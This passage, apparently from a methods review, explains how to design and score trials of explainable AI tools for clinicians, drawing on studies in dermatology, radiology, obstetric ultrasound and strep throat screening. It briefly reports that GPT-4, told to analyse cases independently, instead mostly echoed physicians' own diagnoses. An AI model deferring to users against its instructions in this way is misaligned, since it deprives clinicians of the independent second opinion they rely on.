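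Practice effects cancel only if practice helps equally whichever condition comes first. Suppose clinicians in groups 3 and 4 learn from the explanations in session 1 that the AI often mistakes a ruler in the photograph for a sign of melanoma. They will then catch errors in their answer-only session that they would otherwise have missed. Groups 1 and 2 have their answer-only session first, so they can't use that knowledge in it. The answer-only scores of groups 3 and 4 therefore rise, and the trial underestimates the benefit of the explanation.

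A longer washout won't help much, because clinicians are unlikely to forget what the explanations taught them about the AI. Investigators can look for this carryover by analysing session 1 on its own, as if it were a parallel-group trial, but that analysis lacks the precision they chose a crossover to gain. If they expect such lasting learning, they should use parallel groups from the start.

### Random assignment case by case

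Software can also decide at random, for each case, whether the clinician sees an explanation. A radiologist might read 40 scans in one sitting and see heat maps on 20 of them. She sees each scan only once, so she cannot remember it from an earlier reading. Practice and fatigue affect both conditions about equally, because cases with and without explanations are mixed throughout the session. Investigators should balance the assignments so that each case appears with an explanation for half of the clinicians.

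When a session mixes cases with and without explanations, an explanation on one case can affect how a clinician judges the next. If a heat map on the fourth scan highlights a patient's necklace, the radiologist may doubt the AI's answer on the fifth, where she sees no heat map. This spill-over makes the two conditions more alike. Suppose clinicians who never see explanations accept 50% of the AI's wrong answers and clinicians who always see them accept 30%. If half of the extra caution carries over to cases without explanations, clinicians in a mixed session will accept 40% of the wrong answers on those cases, and the trial will measure a benefit of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

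Case-by-case assignment suits questions about a single decision, such as whether a heat map helps a radiologist find a small tumour, but it is a poor choice for studying trust calibration because clinicians form their view of the AI over many cases.

### Staged designs and the third look

In a staged design, every clinician follows the same sequence, so recruiting more clinicians doesn't balance the order. Nicolson and colleagues used this design in a study where ten clinicians estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. At least 24 hours later, the clinicians judged the images again with the AI's estimate, and after at least another 24 hours they judged them with both the estimate and the explanation.

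| Measure | Unaided | With AI answer | With explanation added | P value for adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 0.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
| Estimates inside the AI's range, usually about two weeks wide | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice (0 = estimate unchanged, 1 = AI's estimate adopted) | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
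| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.084 |

Seeing the AI's answer reduced the clinicians' error by about a third (P = 0.008), but their error would have been lower still if they had copied the AI, whose mean error was 9.4 days. Adding the explanation raised their confidence but had no significant effect on error, trust or reliance.

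Nicolson and colleagues tested the change in error as if different clinicians had taken part in the second and third stages. They also list each clinician's change, so a paired calculation is possible. Six of the ten improved and four got worse. Error fell by 1.4 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7 days. With ten clinicians, the study could have missed a useful benefit or a modest harm.

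More clinicians would narrow that interval but would not make it a measure of the explanation alone, because

change from stage 2 to stage 3 = effect of the explanation + effect of a third look

The data can't distinguish between two possibilities. If a third look at the images would have reduced the error by one day anyway, the explanation reduced it by only a further 0.4 days. If fatigue would otherwise have increased the error by one day, the explanation reduced it by 2.4 days.

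Practice is a particular concern here because the task was new to all the clinicians, and people usually improve fastest at unfamiliar tasks. Sonographers normally estimate foetal age by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart, but these clinicians had to judge it by eye. Fatigue is also plausible, since the third stage brought each clinician's total to 195 judgements. In that stage, one clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", but a third pass through 65 images could also have caused the loss of interest.

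The rise in confidence has the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues compared clinicians who found the explanations helpful with those who didn't. In the third stage, the first group gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3. The researchers interpret this as a sign that explanations helped these clinicians tell their good estimates from their bad ones. But the clinicians didn't report whether the explanations had helped until after the third stage, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

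Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a staged experiment outside medicine, in which 27 students solved visual puzzles. For each puzzle, a student chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 at the same stages (P = 0.010 for the last step).

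If repetition alone made people more confident, their confidence should also have risen at the second stage, and it did not. This is evidence that the explanation caused the later rise, but only weak evidence, because the AI's answer contradicted many of the students' first choices and the resulting doubt could have hidden an effect of repetition.

The finding on accuracy is more secure, because Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles with parallel groups. Students in those groups saw the AI's answer and the explanation together and answered only once, so a third look can't account for their result. The explanations again produced no significant gain. The parallel experiment also addresses another weakness of staged designs, which is that people see the explanation only after deciding what to make of the AI's answer. The explanation might influence them more if they saw both together,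 as they would in most clinical software.

Investigators can fix a staged design by adding a control group at the third stage. All clinicians first judge the cases unaided, then with the AI's answer. At the third stage, a randomly chosen half see the explanation, while the other half see the AI's answer again. If the first group improves by 1.4 days and the second by 1.0, the explanation accounts for 0.4 days of the improvement. This design keeps each clinician's earlier judgements and removes the effect of repetition from the estimate.

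### Two melanoma studies with a fixed order

The two melanoma experiments by Chanda and colleagues have results that appear to conflict. In the 2025 eye-tracking study, explanations raised balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 points. In the 2024 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the gain was only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

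Neither study varied the order. The explanation always came last, in the third round of the 2024 study and the second round of the 2025 study, which had no unaided round. Both studies showed each participant the same images in the same sequence in every round, left at least two weeks between rounds, and did not tell participants that the images were the same.

Practice alone could explain the 2025 gain of 2.8 points. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per person. If repeating the exercise led about half the dermatologists to get one more image right, the study would have found the same gain with a useless explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, and that accuracy could have changed because participants were more diligent in one round than the other.

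The eye-tracking study included 51 dermatologists online and 25 on site. The online group gained 3.2 points and the on-site group 2.3, though the on-site gain was not significant on its own. The similarity of the gains makes chance a less likely explanation, but practice could still explain them because both groups followed the same order.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. The 2025 AI was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. These reasons are plausible, but practice could produce the same pattern. People tend to improve more between their first and second attempts than between their second and third. The explanation came on the second attempt in 2025 and on the third in 2024, so practice may account for part of the larger gain in 2025.

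In the first round of the 2024 study, clinicians had to mark suspicious areas on each image and choose their reasons from a list of features, such as "grey patterns". The AI's explanations in the third round used the same list, so the clinicians had already practised with its vocabulary and may have found the explanations easier to use than a newcomer would. The marking also lengthened the first round, which took up to 30 minutes compared with 10 to 12 for the second, so the 6.1-point gain from the AI's answer coincided with a switch to a lighter task.

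Both studies would have been more convincing if they had varied the order between participants. In the 2025 study, half of the dermatologists could have seen the explanations in the first round and the AI's answers alone in the second, with no extra participants or images. New images in the second round would have been better still, because the dermatologists who started with explanations might have remembered some of them.

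Fatigue limits how many images participants can assess in one session. In a pilot for the eye-tracking study, participants tired when they had more than 20 images, so the researchers settled on 16. A crossover with two fresh sets of 16 would stay within that limit if participants assessed each set on a different day.

### Should clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI?

A dermatologist who agrees with the AI might have made the same diagnosis without it. Asking for her diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer shows whether she had already reached it. The eye-tracking study displayed each image and the AI's diagnosis together, so it measured how often dermatologists agreed with the AI but not how often the AI changed their minds.

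Recording an initial diagnosis also lets researchers detect harm that an average would hide. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had one group of physicians answer written cases before and after consulting an AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Without the first set of answers, the researchers would have seen only the net improvement.

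Clinicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may defend it because they have committed to it, or they may study the case more carefully than they would have with the AI's answer in front of them. In the staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This shows that people resist advice when they feel sure, but not that committing to an answer made them resist. To test that, investigators have to vary whether participants record a diagnosis before or after they see the AI's answer.

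Everett and colleagues did so with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the AI the case and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave the AI the case and their answers before revising them. The AI gave its reasons in both groups, so the trial tests the effect of order, not of explanations.

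The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The investigators had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. A very large effect of order is therefore unlikely, but one large enough to matter to a hospital remains possible. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (P = 0.026). That test did not account for each physician contributing several cases, so the P value is probably too low.

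The 75% score for conventional resources is easy to misread as the result of a third group. It comes from the AI-second group's own answers before they saw the AI. The trial therefore contains two kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI second − conventional resources | 6.8 points | 4.0 to 9.6 | The same physicians before and after |
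| AI first − conventional resources | 9.9 points | 4.7 to 15 | Different physicians |

The first interval is about half as wide because it comes from comparing physicians with themselves. But the 6.8 points include any benefit of reviewing a case a second time. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how large that benefit was.

Several other differences between the groups make it hard to attribute the 3.0 points to order. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals, which makes chance imbalances more likely. In the AI-first group, 56% of physicians came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, compared with 35% in the AI-second group. The AI also produced a table comparing its assessment with the physician's. The AI-first group saw this table only if they asked for it, while the AI-second group saw it automatically,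 except in the 10% of cases where the AI left it out.

The AI's answers also differed between the groups. The investigators had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's views, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, but matched a physician's three diagnoses in only 3% when it hadn't. Physicians who went first therefore got a less independent second opinion. Freezing the AI's answers before the trial prevents this.

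Even a clear advantage for showing the AI's answer first might not hold with a weaker AI. GPT-4 alone scored 87% on these cases, well above the physicians' 75%, so physicians who followed it would usually have benefited. A trial of order should include enough wrong AI answers to show how seeing one first affects clinicians.

The best default is the order that the hospital plans to use, whether its software will display the AI's answer as soon as the scan opens or only after the radiologist records a finding. Investigators who don't know which order a hospital will choose can randomise it. Half of the clinicians in the answer-only arm and half in the explanation arm would commit to a diagnosis first, and the rest would see the AI's output immediately. This tests whether explanations work differently for clinicians who have already committed to a diagnosis, but detecting such a difference requires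 a large trial.

A trial can measure the explanation's average effect on reliance without asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Suppose that, for cases the AI classifies as melanoma, 60% of clinicians diagnose melanoma in the unaided arm, 75% in the answer-only arm and 80% in the explanation arm. The AI's answer raised the rate by 15 points, and the explanation raised it by another five. The five-point figure doesn't depend on the unaided rate, because randomisation gives the answer-only and explanation arms the same expected starting point. Investigators need a first diagnosis only if they want to know which individual decisions changed.

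## Which cases should be used, and how is diagnostic accuracy scored?

In the earlier example of 100 moles, an explanation raised accuracy but would have lowered it on a harder set of cases. The choice of cases therefore matters as much as the choice of arms.

### The reference standard

Investigators score each diagnosis against a reference standard, the method used to establish the true diagnosis of each case. For a mole, this is usually a biopsy. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) used throat cultures to establish which patients had strep throat. When no single test can establish the diagnosis, investigators usually ask a panel of experts to decide it from the patient's full record, including what happened later.

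The panel must not see the AI's answer or its explanation. Experts who have seen them may adopt some of the AI's mistakes, and clinicians who copy those mistakes would then be scored as correct. Each expert should also judge the case alone before the panel discusses it.

A reference standard that makes random errors will hide part of a real effect. If there are two possible diagnoses and the reference is wrong on a share *e* of cases, whatever the clinicians say, then

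measured difference between arms = true difference × (1 − 2*e*)

A panel that is wrong 10% of the time turns a five-point gain into a four-point gain.

The reference standard also affects which cases are available. Doctors biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a set of only biopsied moles leaves out most of the easy, harmless ones. Dropping every case on which the experts disagreed, by contrast, makes the set easier than real practice.

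### Choosing a measure

A yes-or-no diagnosis has four possible results. A diseased patient is a true positive (TP) if the clinician calls them diseased and a false negative (FN) if the clinician calls them healthy. A healthy patient is a true negative (TN) if the clinician calls them healthy and a false positive (FP) if the clinician calls them diseased.

| Measure | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
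| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Always, for a yes-or-no diagnosis; shows how many diseased patients clinicians find |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Always, beside sensitivity; shows how many healthy patients clinicians clear |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | When one number is needed and diseased and healthy cases are unequal in number |
| Area under the ROC curve | (pairs in which the diseased case has the higher rating + half of tied pairs) / all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case | When clinicians rate how likely disease is |
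| Top-1 accuracy | cases where the first diagnosis is correct / all cases | Free-text diagnoses, when the clinician must act on one |
| Top-3 accuracy | cases where any of the first three diagnoses is correct / all cases | Free-text diagnoses, when a shortlist guides further tests |
| Mean absolute error | sum of the distances between estimate and truth / number of cases | Estimates such as foetal age |

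Plain accuracy, the share of all cases diagnosed correctly, is misleading when disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, a clinician who calls every mole harmless scores 95%, but her balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50%, the same as guessing.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a change. Suppose an explanation makes dermatologists more willing to diagnose melanoma, so that sensitivity rises from 80% to 88% and specificity falls from 80% to 72%. Balanced accuracy stays at 80%, although more patients with melanoma get treatment and more patients without it have a harmless mole removed. Trials should therefore report sensitivity and specificity even when the main outcome combines them.

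The area under the ROC curve measures how well clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles. It doesn't change if an explanation only makes them more or less ready to diagnose melanoma. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off rating for calling a case diseased moves from strict to lenient. An area of 1 means that every diseased case got a higher rating than every healthy one, and 0.5 means the ratings were no better than chance. The area can't replace the sensitivity and specificity of clinicians' decisions, because a patient either has a biopsy or doesn't.

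Top-3 accuracy is easy to inflate because a physician can list the AI's suggestion third without believing it and still get credit if it is correct. Investigators should ask for the same number of diagnoses in every arm and report top-1 accuracy as well. They also need to define when the AI counts as correct, since a list with the true diagnosis in fourth place could be scored either way.

When clinicians give numerical estimates, the average signed error should be reported with the average absolute error. If half of the estimates are ten days too high and half are ten days too low, the average signed error is zero and the average absolute error is ten days. If all of them are ten days too high, the absolute error is the same, but the average signed error is also ten days, which shows a bias that training could correct.

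Clinicians' next steps are worth scoring as well as their diagnoses. Gomez and colleagues also asked clinicians what they would do next. Clinicians wanted a confirmatory test for 30% of the patients without strep throat when they used an older scoring rule, and for 40% to 51% when they used the AI. A trial that recorded only diagnoses would have missed those extra tests.

### Keeping scorers blind

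Someone has to judge whether a free-text diagnosis is correct, for example whether "metastatic cancer" counts when the patient has metastatic melanoma of the eye. Scorers who know a response came from the explanation arm may be more generous, especially if they helped to build the AI.

Investigators can prevent this by writing the rules on synonyms and required detail in advance, removing the arm labels, and shuffling the responses from all arms together. Two people should then score each response separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The wording may still reveal the arm if a clinician has pasted in the AI's phrases. Asking for the diagnosis in a short field, separate from any reasoning, makes that less likely.

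Chanda and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to score free-text answers from other language models. The judge was not given the name of the model that wrote each answer, and it accepted synonyms only if they were as specific as the reference diagnosis. The same method could score clinicians' answers at low cost. Investigators should check a sample by hand, because the judge may give higher scores to answers phrased like AI text, which would inflate the scores of the arms with AI.

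### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

Let *r* be the AI's accuracy on the case set. Clinicians' accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This holds in every arm, whatever the number of possible diagnoses, so the explanation's overall effect is *r* times its effect when the AI is right, plus (1 − *r*) times its effect when the AI is wrong.

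In an invented example, clinicians who see only the AI's answer are correct on 88% of the cases the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. With an explanation added, they are correct on 93% and 30%. The explanation has made them more willing to follow the AI, which raises their accuracy by five percentage points on the first group of cases and lowers it by ten on the second.

| AI's accuracy on the case set | Answer only | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
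|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.2% | 86.7% | +3.5 points |
| 66.7% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 61.5% | −2.5 points |

The clinicians behave the same way in all three rows, and only the case set changes. The break-even point is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 10 / (5 + 10), or two-thirds.

A trial must therefore report, for every arm, clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. A hospital can then combine these two figures with its own value of *r* to estimate its clinicians' overall accuracy. The trial's overall accuracy alone applies only to hospitals where the AI is wrong as often as it was in the trial.

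The same split works for sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, investigators take only the diseased cases and replace *r* with the AI's sensitivity. For specificity, they take only the healthy cases and use the AI's specificity.

### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

In an experiment published in 2024, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", an invented tool that the researchers described as about as good as experts. The tool gave the right diagnosis on six X-rays and a wrong one on two, and the two it got wrong were chosen at random for each physician.

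The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | With a typical example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | +7.5 points |
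| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 points |

The 7.5-point advantage of boxes was statistically significant (P < 0.001), while the 2.5-point disadvantage was not (P = 0.39). Taken at face value, these estimates imply that boxes would be the better choice if the AI is correct in more than 25% of cases, as any useful AI would be.

The second row is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The published standard errors for its two percentages are about one point each, but they should be about three. They appear to have been calculated from all 1,735 decisions in the study instead of the 191 or 238 in each cell. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. If boxes really made the result in that row 11 points worse, they would help overall only if the AI was right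 about 60% of the time or more.

Boxes may have encouraged uncritical agreement. Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice, which they describe as a rough gauge of reliance without verification. Physicians shown boxes agreed faster, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They may not have noticed this influence, since ratings of their own confidence and of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two groups.

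The experiment had no answer-only arm, so it shows which of the two explanations did better but not whether either helped. When the advice was correct, the boxes may have raised accuracy by 7.5 points, or the typical examples may have lowered it by 7.5. Physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so their unaided accuracy is unknown.

Three radiologists, not an AI, created the explanations to imitate a high-performing system. Boxes placed by an expert are probably tidier than a real heat map, which may spread over half a lung or highlight a label in the corner. The radiologists also made the explanations more precise when the tool's stated confidence was high. But the researchers had drawn that confidence at random, so a precise box was no more likely than a vague one to accompany correct advice. Physicians therefore couldn't use the quality of an explanation to spot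 wrong advice, though they might be able to with a real system.

When the advice was correct, two of the eight X-rays accounted for about 60% of the average gain from boxes. Accuracy rose from 46% to 64% on a rib fracture and from 80% to 97% on a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest). A different choice of eight X-rays could easily have produced a much smaller effect.

### Deliberately biased models

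The trial by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) had an answer-only arm. Its 457 clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each clinician was assigned two vignettes without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. In the explanation arm, every prediction came with a heat map of the chest X-ray.

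*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the rules behind the three biased models. One always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

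Without AI, clinicians were accurate 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model and by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) with the biased one. They did not reverse the 11-point loss, but the data are consistent with a recovery of up to seven points.

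The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician would have to notice the highlighted bones, realise that low bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age alone. That is difficult for someone new to the system. A sentence stating that the prediction was based on the patient's age would be a fairer test of whether clinicians can catch a bias once they understand it.

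The trial's split between standard and biased predictions isn't quite the one in the identity above. Biased predictions can be correct, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia, and the standard model also makes mistakes. The scoring may also understate the harm. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by all assessments, and that clinicians made three assessments per vignette, only one of which involved the bias. If the entire drop in accuracy came from that assessment, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points. Scoring each disease separately, according to whether the prediction shown for it was right, would avoid both problems.

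### An AI that was never wrong

Gomez and colleagues asked 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from a photograph and a list of symptoms. For the first four cases, clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a standard rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from age and symptoms. For four more, they had a mock-up AI whose answer came with either its accuracy figures, the weight it gave to features such as pus or redness, or similar past cases. The AI's answer was always correct.

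On such a set *r* equals 1, so the second half of the identity disappears. No clinician could over-rely on the AI, because following it was never a mistake. With two possible diagnoses and an AI that is always right, agreeing with the AI and being correct are the same thing:

| Addition to the AI's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
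| Accuracy figures | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Feature weights | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Similar cases | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last two columns match except for rounding. An explanation that led every clinician to accept all of the AI's advice would have scored 100%. The data can't show whether similar cases helped clinicians to recognise a healthy throat or made them more likely to accept the AI's advice regardless.

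The researchers acknowledge using only correct advice and say they did so to keep the study short. Making one of the four AI answers wrong would not have lengthened the study, although one error per clinician gives only a rough estimate.

### Real errors or staged ones

Investigators can use real AI mistakes or invent them. Prinster and colleagues invented theirs, so they could show the same X-ray with right advice to some physicians and wrong advice to others. A difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice therefore could not come from the difficulty of the X-rays.

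AI errors tend to occur on hard cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Physicians also found the complex cases hard, and without AI they chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. When an AI fails on the same cases as its users, a trial that distributes AI errors at random will overestimate how well users can correct them.

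Some errors are also more convincing than others. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the tool mislabeled one patient's pneumonia as congested blood vessels in the lungs, and 53% of the physicians who saw this advice still gave the right diagnosis. When it reported a nodule in the patient with the rib fracture, only 14% did. The fracture was hard to find even with correct advice, so some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the case. An unaided arm helps separate case difficulty from the effect of the wrong advice, because it measures how many clinicians find the diagnosis on their own and how many make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice.

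In the language-model study by Chanda and colleagues, the system's errors varied in how well their citations seemed to support them. The system answered dermatology questions and cited passages from textbooks and guidelines. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the system. Physicians who judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its citations more favorably. Still, a trial that used only errors with plainly unsupportive citations would make clinicians look very good at rejecting wrong answers.

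Invented errors should therefore imitate the AI's own. Investigators can list the mistakes the AI made in testing, note which diagnosis it gave in place of the correct one, and invent errors in the same proportions. Real errors are the better default when there are enough of them, because they come with the explanations the AI produced. For an invented error, investigators must also invent an explanation and guess how obvious it should make the mistake.

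### Oversampling errors and reweighting

Real errors become scarce as models improve. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a random set of 40 cases will contain about two errors. At 99%, most sets of 40 will contain none, yet a clinician can only do better than the AI by catching its errors.

The solution is to oversample the AI's errors. Investigators first run the frozen AI on a large archive of cases with known diagnoses. At 95% accuracy, an archive of 2,000 scans, for example, would yield about 100 errors. Investigators then draw 12 of the errors and 28 of the correct answers at random, because people who pick errors by hand tend to pick the dramatic ones.

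*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial with 22 physicians and 16 vignettes. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in eight vignettes and missed it in the other eight. An even split provides equal numbers of cases for measuring physicians' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, but the overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a hospital would see if its AI erred less often.

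Reweighting corrects for this. Investigators estimate accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, then combine the two estimates using the hospital's value of *r* instead of the trial's. The invented explanation raises accuracy by five points when the AI is right and lowers it by ten when the AI is wrong. In a set with 28 right answers and 12 wrong ones, its raw effect is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10, or half a point. In a hospital where the AI is right 95% of the time, its effect is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10, or 4.25 points.

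The calculation assumes that clinicians respond to each answer as they would in the hospital. But a clinician who sees 12 errors in 40 cases is likely to grow suspicious of the AI and start rejecting its correct answers too. Showing each clinician fewer errors reduces this problem. Each clinician could see four errors from a pool of 24, for example, and the trial would still cover all 24. Investigators can also randomly assign clinicians to case sets with few or many errors and test whether the explanation's effect changes. Withholding feedback on each case keeps clinicians from growing suspicious as quickly, but it also prevents them from learning about the AI as they might at work.

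Investigators mislead clinicians if they tell them the AI is right 95% of the time and then give them a set of cases where it is right on 70%. A reasonable compromise is to give the AI's accuracy for routine patients and add that the study cases are not a typical sample.

### How common the disease should be

Most trials also oversample disease. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA accepts that a trial in routine care may be impractical for a very rare disease because it would need an enormous number of patients. A reader study can avoid this problem by including more diseased cases.

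The proportion of diseased cases in a trial affects which kinds of AI error clinicians see. Suppose that 1% of people at a screening clinic have cancer and that the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Among 10,000 people, it will miss 10 cancers and raise 990 false alarms, so 99% of its errors are false alarms. In a trial with equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, half of its errors would be missed cancers. An explanation that helps clinicians dismiss false alarms but makes them more likely to accept the AI's missed cancers could show no benefit in the trial. In the clinic, the same explanation could raise overall accuracy and still lead to deaths.

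Reweighting should therefore use four groups: cancers the AI found, cancers it missed, healthy people it cleared and healthy people it flagged. Expected accuracy in the clinic is the average of the clinicians' accuracy in the four groups, weighted by each group's share of the clinic's patients. This average counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so the report should also give the accuracy in each group.

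Some trial measures don't apply in the clinic without this adjustment. Gomez and colleagues report positive predictive value, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, from a set of cases in which half of the patients had strep throat. Clinicians reached a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.90 on similar cases. At those rates, about 86% of positive diagnoses would be correct if half of the patients had the infection, but about 41% would be correct if only 10% had it.

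Sensitivity and specificity don't depend mathematically on prevalence, but prevalence can affect them by changing how clinicians behave. A radiologist who finds cancer in every second scan will start to expect it and call more borderline scans positive. Reweighting the results can't correct for this, so the proportion of cases with disease should be no higher than the trial needs.

### Difficulty, floors and ceilings

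If clinicians already diagnose a case correctly with the AI answer alone, an explanation can't improve their accuracy, which is called a ceiling effect. One of Prinster and colleagues' X-rays showed a collapsed right lung, and 97% of physicians in each group diagnosed it when the AI's advice was correct. Cases like this lengthen a trial and provide almost no information about the effect of explanations. Ceiling effects are most common when the AI is correct, which is another reason to include plenty of cases where it is wrong.

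A floor effect occurs when almost nobody gets a case right in the comparison condition. In the strep throat study, clinicians identified only 10% of the infected patients when using the Centor score, compared with 60% to 62% when using the AI. But the Centor score gave these infected patients an 11% to 17% chance of infection, so a clinician who relied on it would have called all of them negative. The AI's display showed the word "positive". A large part of the 50-point gain probably arose because the AI gave clinicians a clear answer while the score gave them a low probability.

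The small number of cases made that floor worse. Each condition had two infected patients, so a clinician's sensitivity could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Gomez and colleagues also excluded participants who failed to identify any infected patients, because they might not have been paying attention. Trials should use separate attention checks to remove inattentive participants, since excluding people for wrong diagnoses inflates the measured sensitivity.

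A pilot with a few unaided clinicians will reveal most of the cases that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. Investigators can then include mostly cases of moderate difficulty, with some easy and hard ones, and weight the results to match the hospital's mix of cases. They should not choose cases because the explanation seemed to help on them in the pilot, since some of that apparent benefit will have been luck.

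Trials should also report results separately for important subgroups, including patients with rare diseases. For the software it covers, the FDA asks for enough cases from each important subgroup, such as patients with a particular second disease or images from a particular type of scanner, to estimate performance in each. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of five junior specialists by disease rarity and describes AI help as particularly valuable for rare diseases, where doctors working alone are least reliable. A case set with only common diseases would have missed much of that benefit.

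### Cases that the AI or the clinicians have seen before

Published cases are convenient because they come with a diagnosis and often a discussion. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, took theirs from a journal's image quiz. But a language model may have been trained on the solutions, in which case its accuracy will be higher on these cases than on new patients. Its explanations may also be better, since it can repeat the published reasoning. Reweighting can correct for the higher accuracy but not for the better explanations.

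Chanda and colleagues tested their models on public exam questions and on questions written from case reports published after the models' training ended. GPT-5 scored 92.7% on the first set and 77.1% on the second. Memorization may explain some of the drop, but the scores aren't comparable because the old questions were multiple choice and the new ones required a written answer. A better test would use the same format for old and new cases and match them for difficulty.

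Finding new cases takes care because the text of a journal article can become public before the article's publication date. Chanda and colleagues looked up the earliest online version or preprint of 1,372 case reports and discarded 96 that had first appeared too early. They also used a language model to screen the questions and removed 457 whose text gave away the answer.

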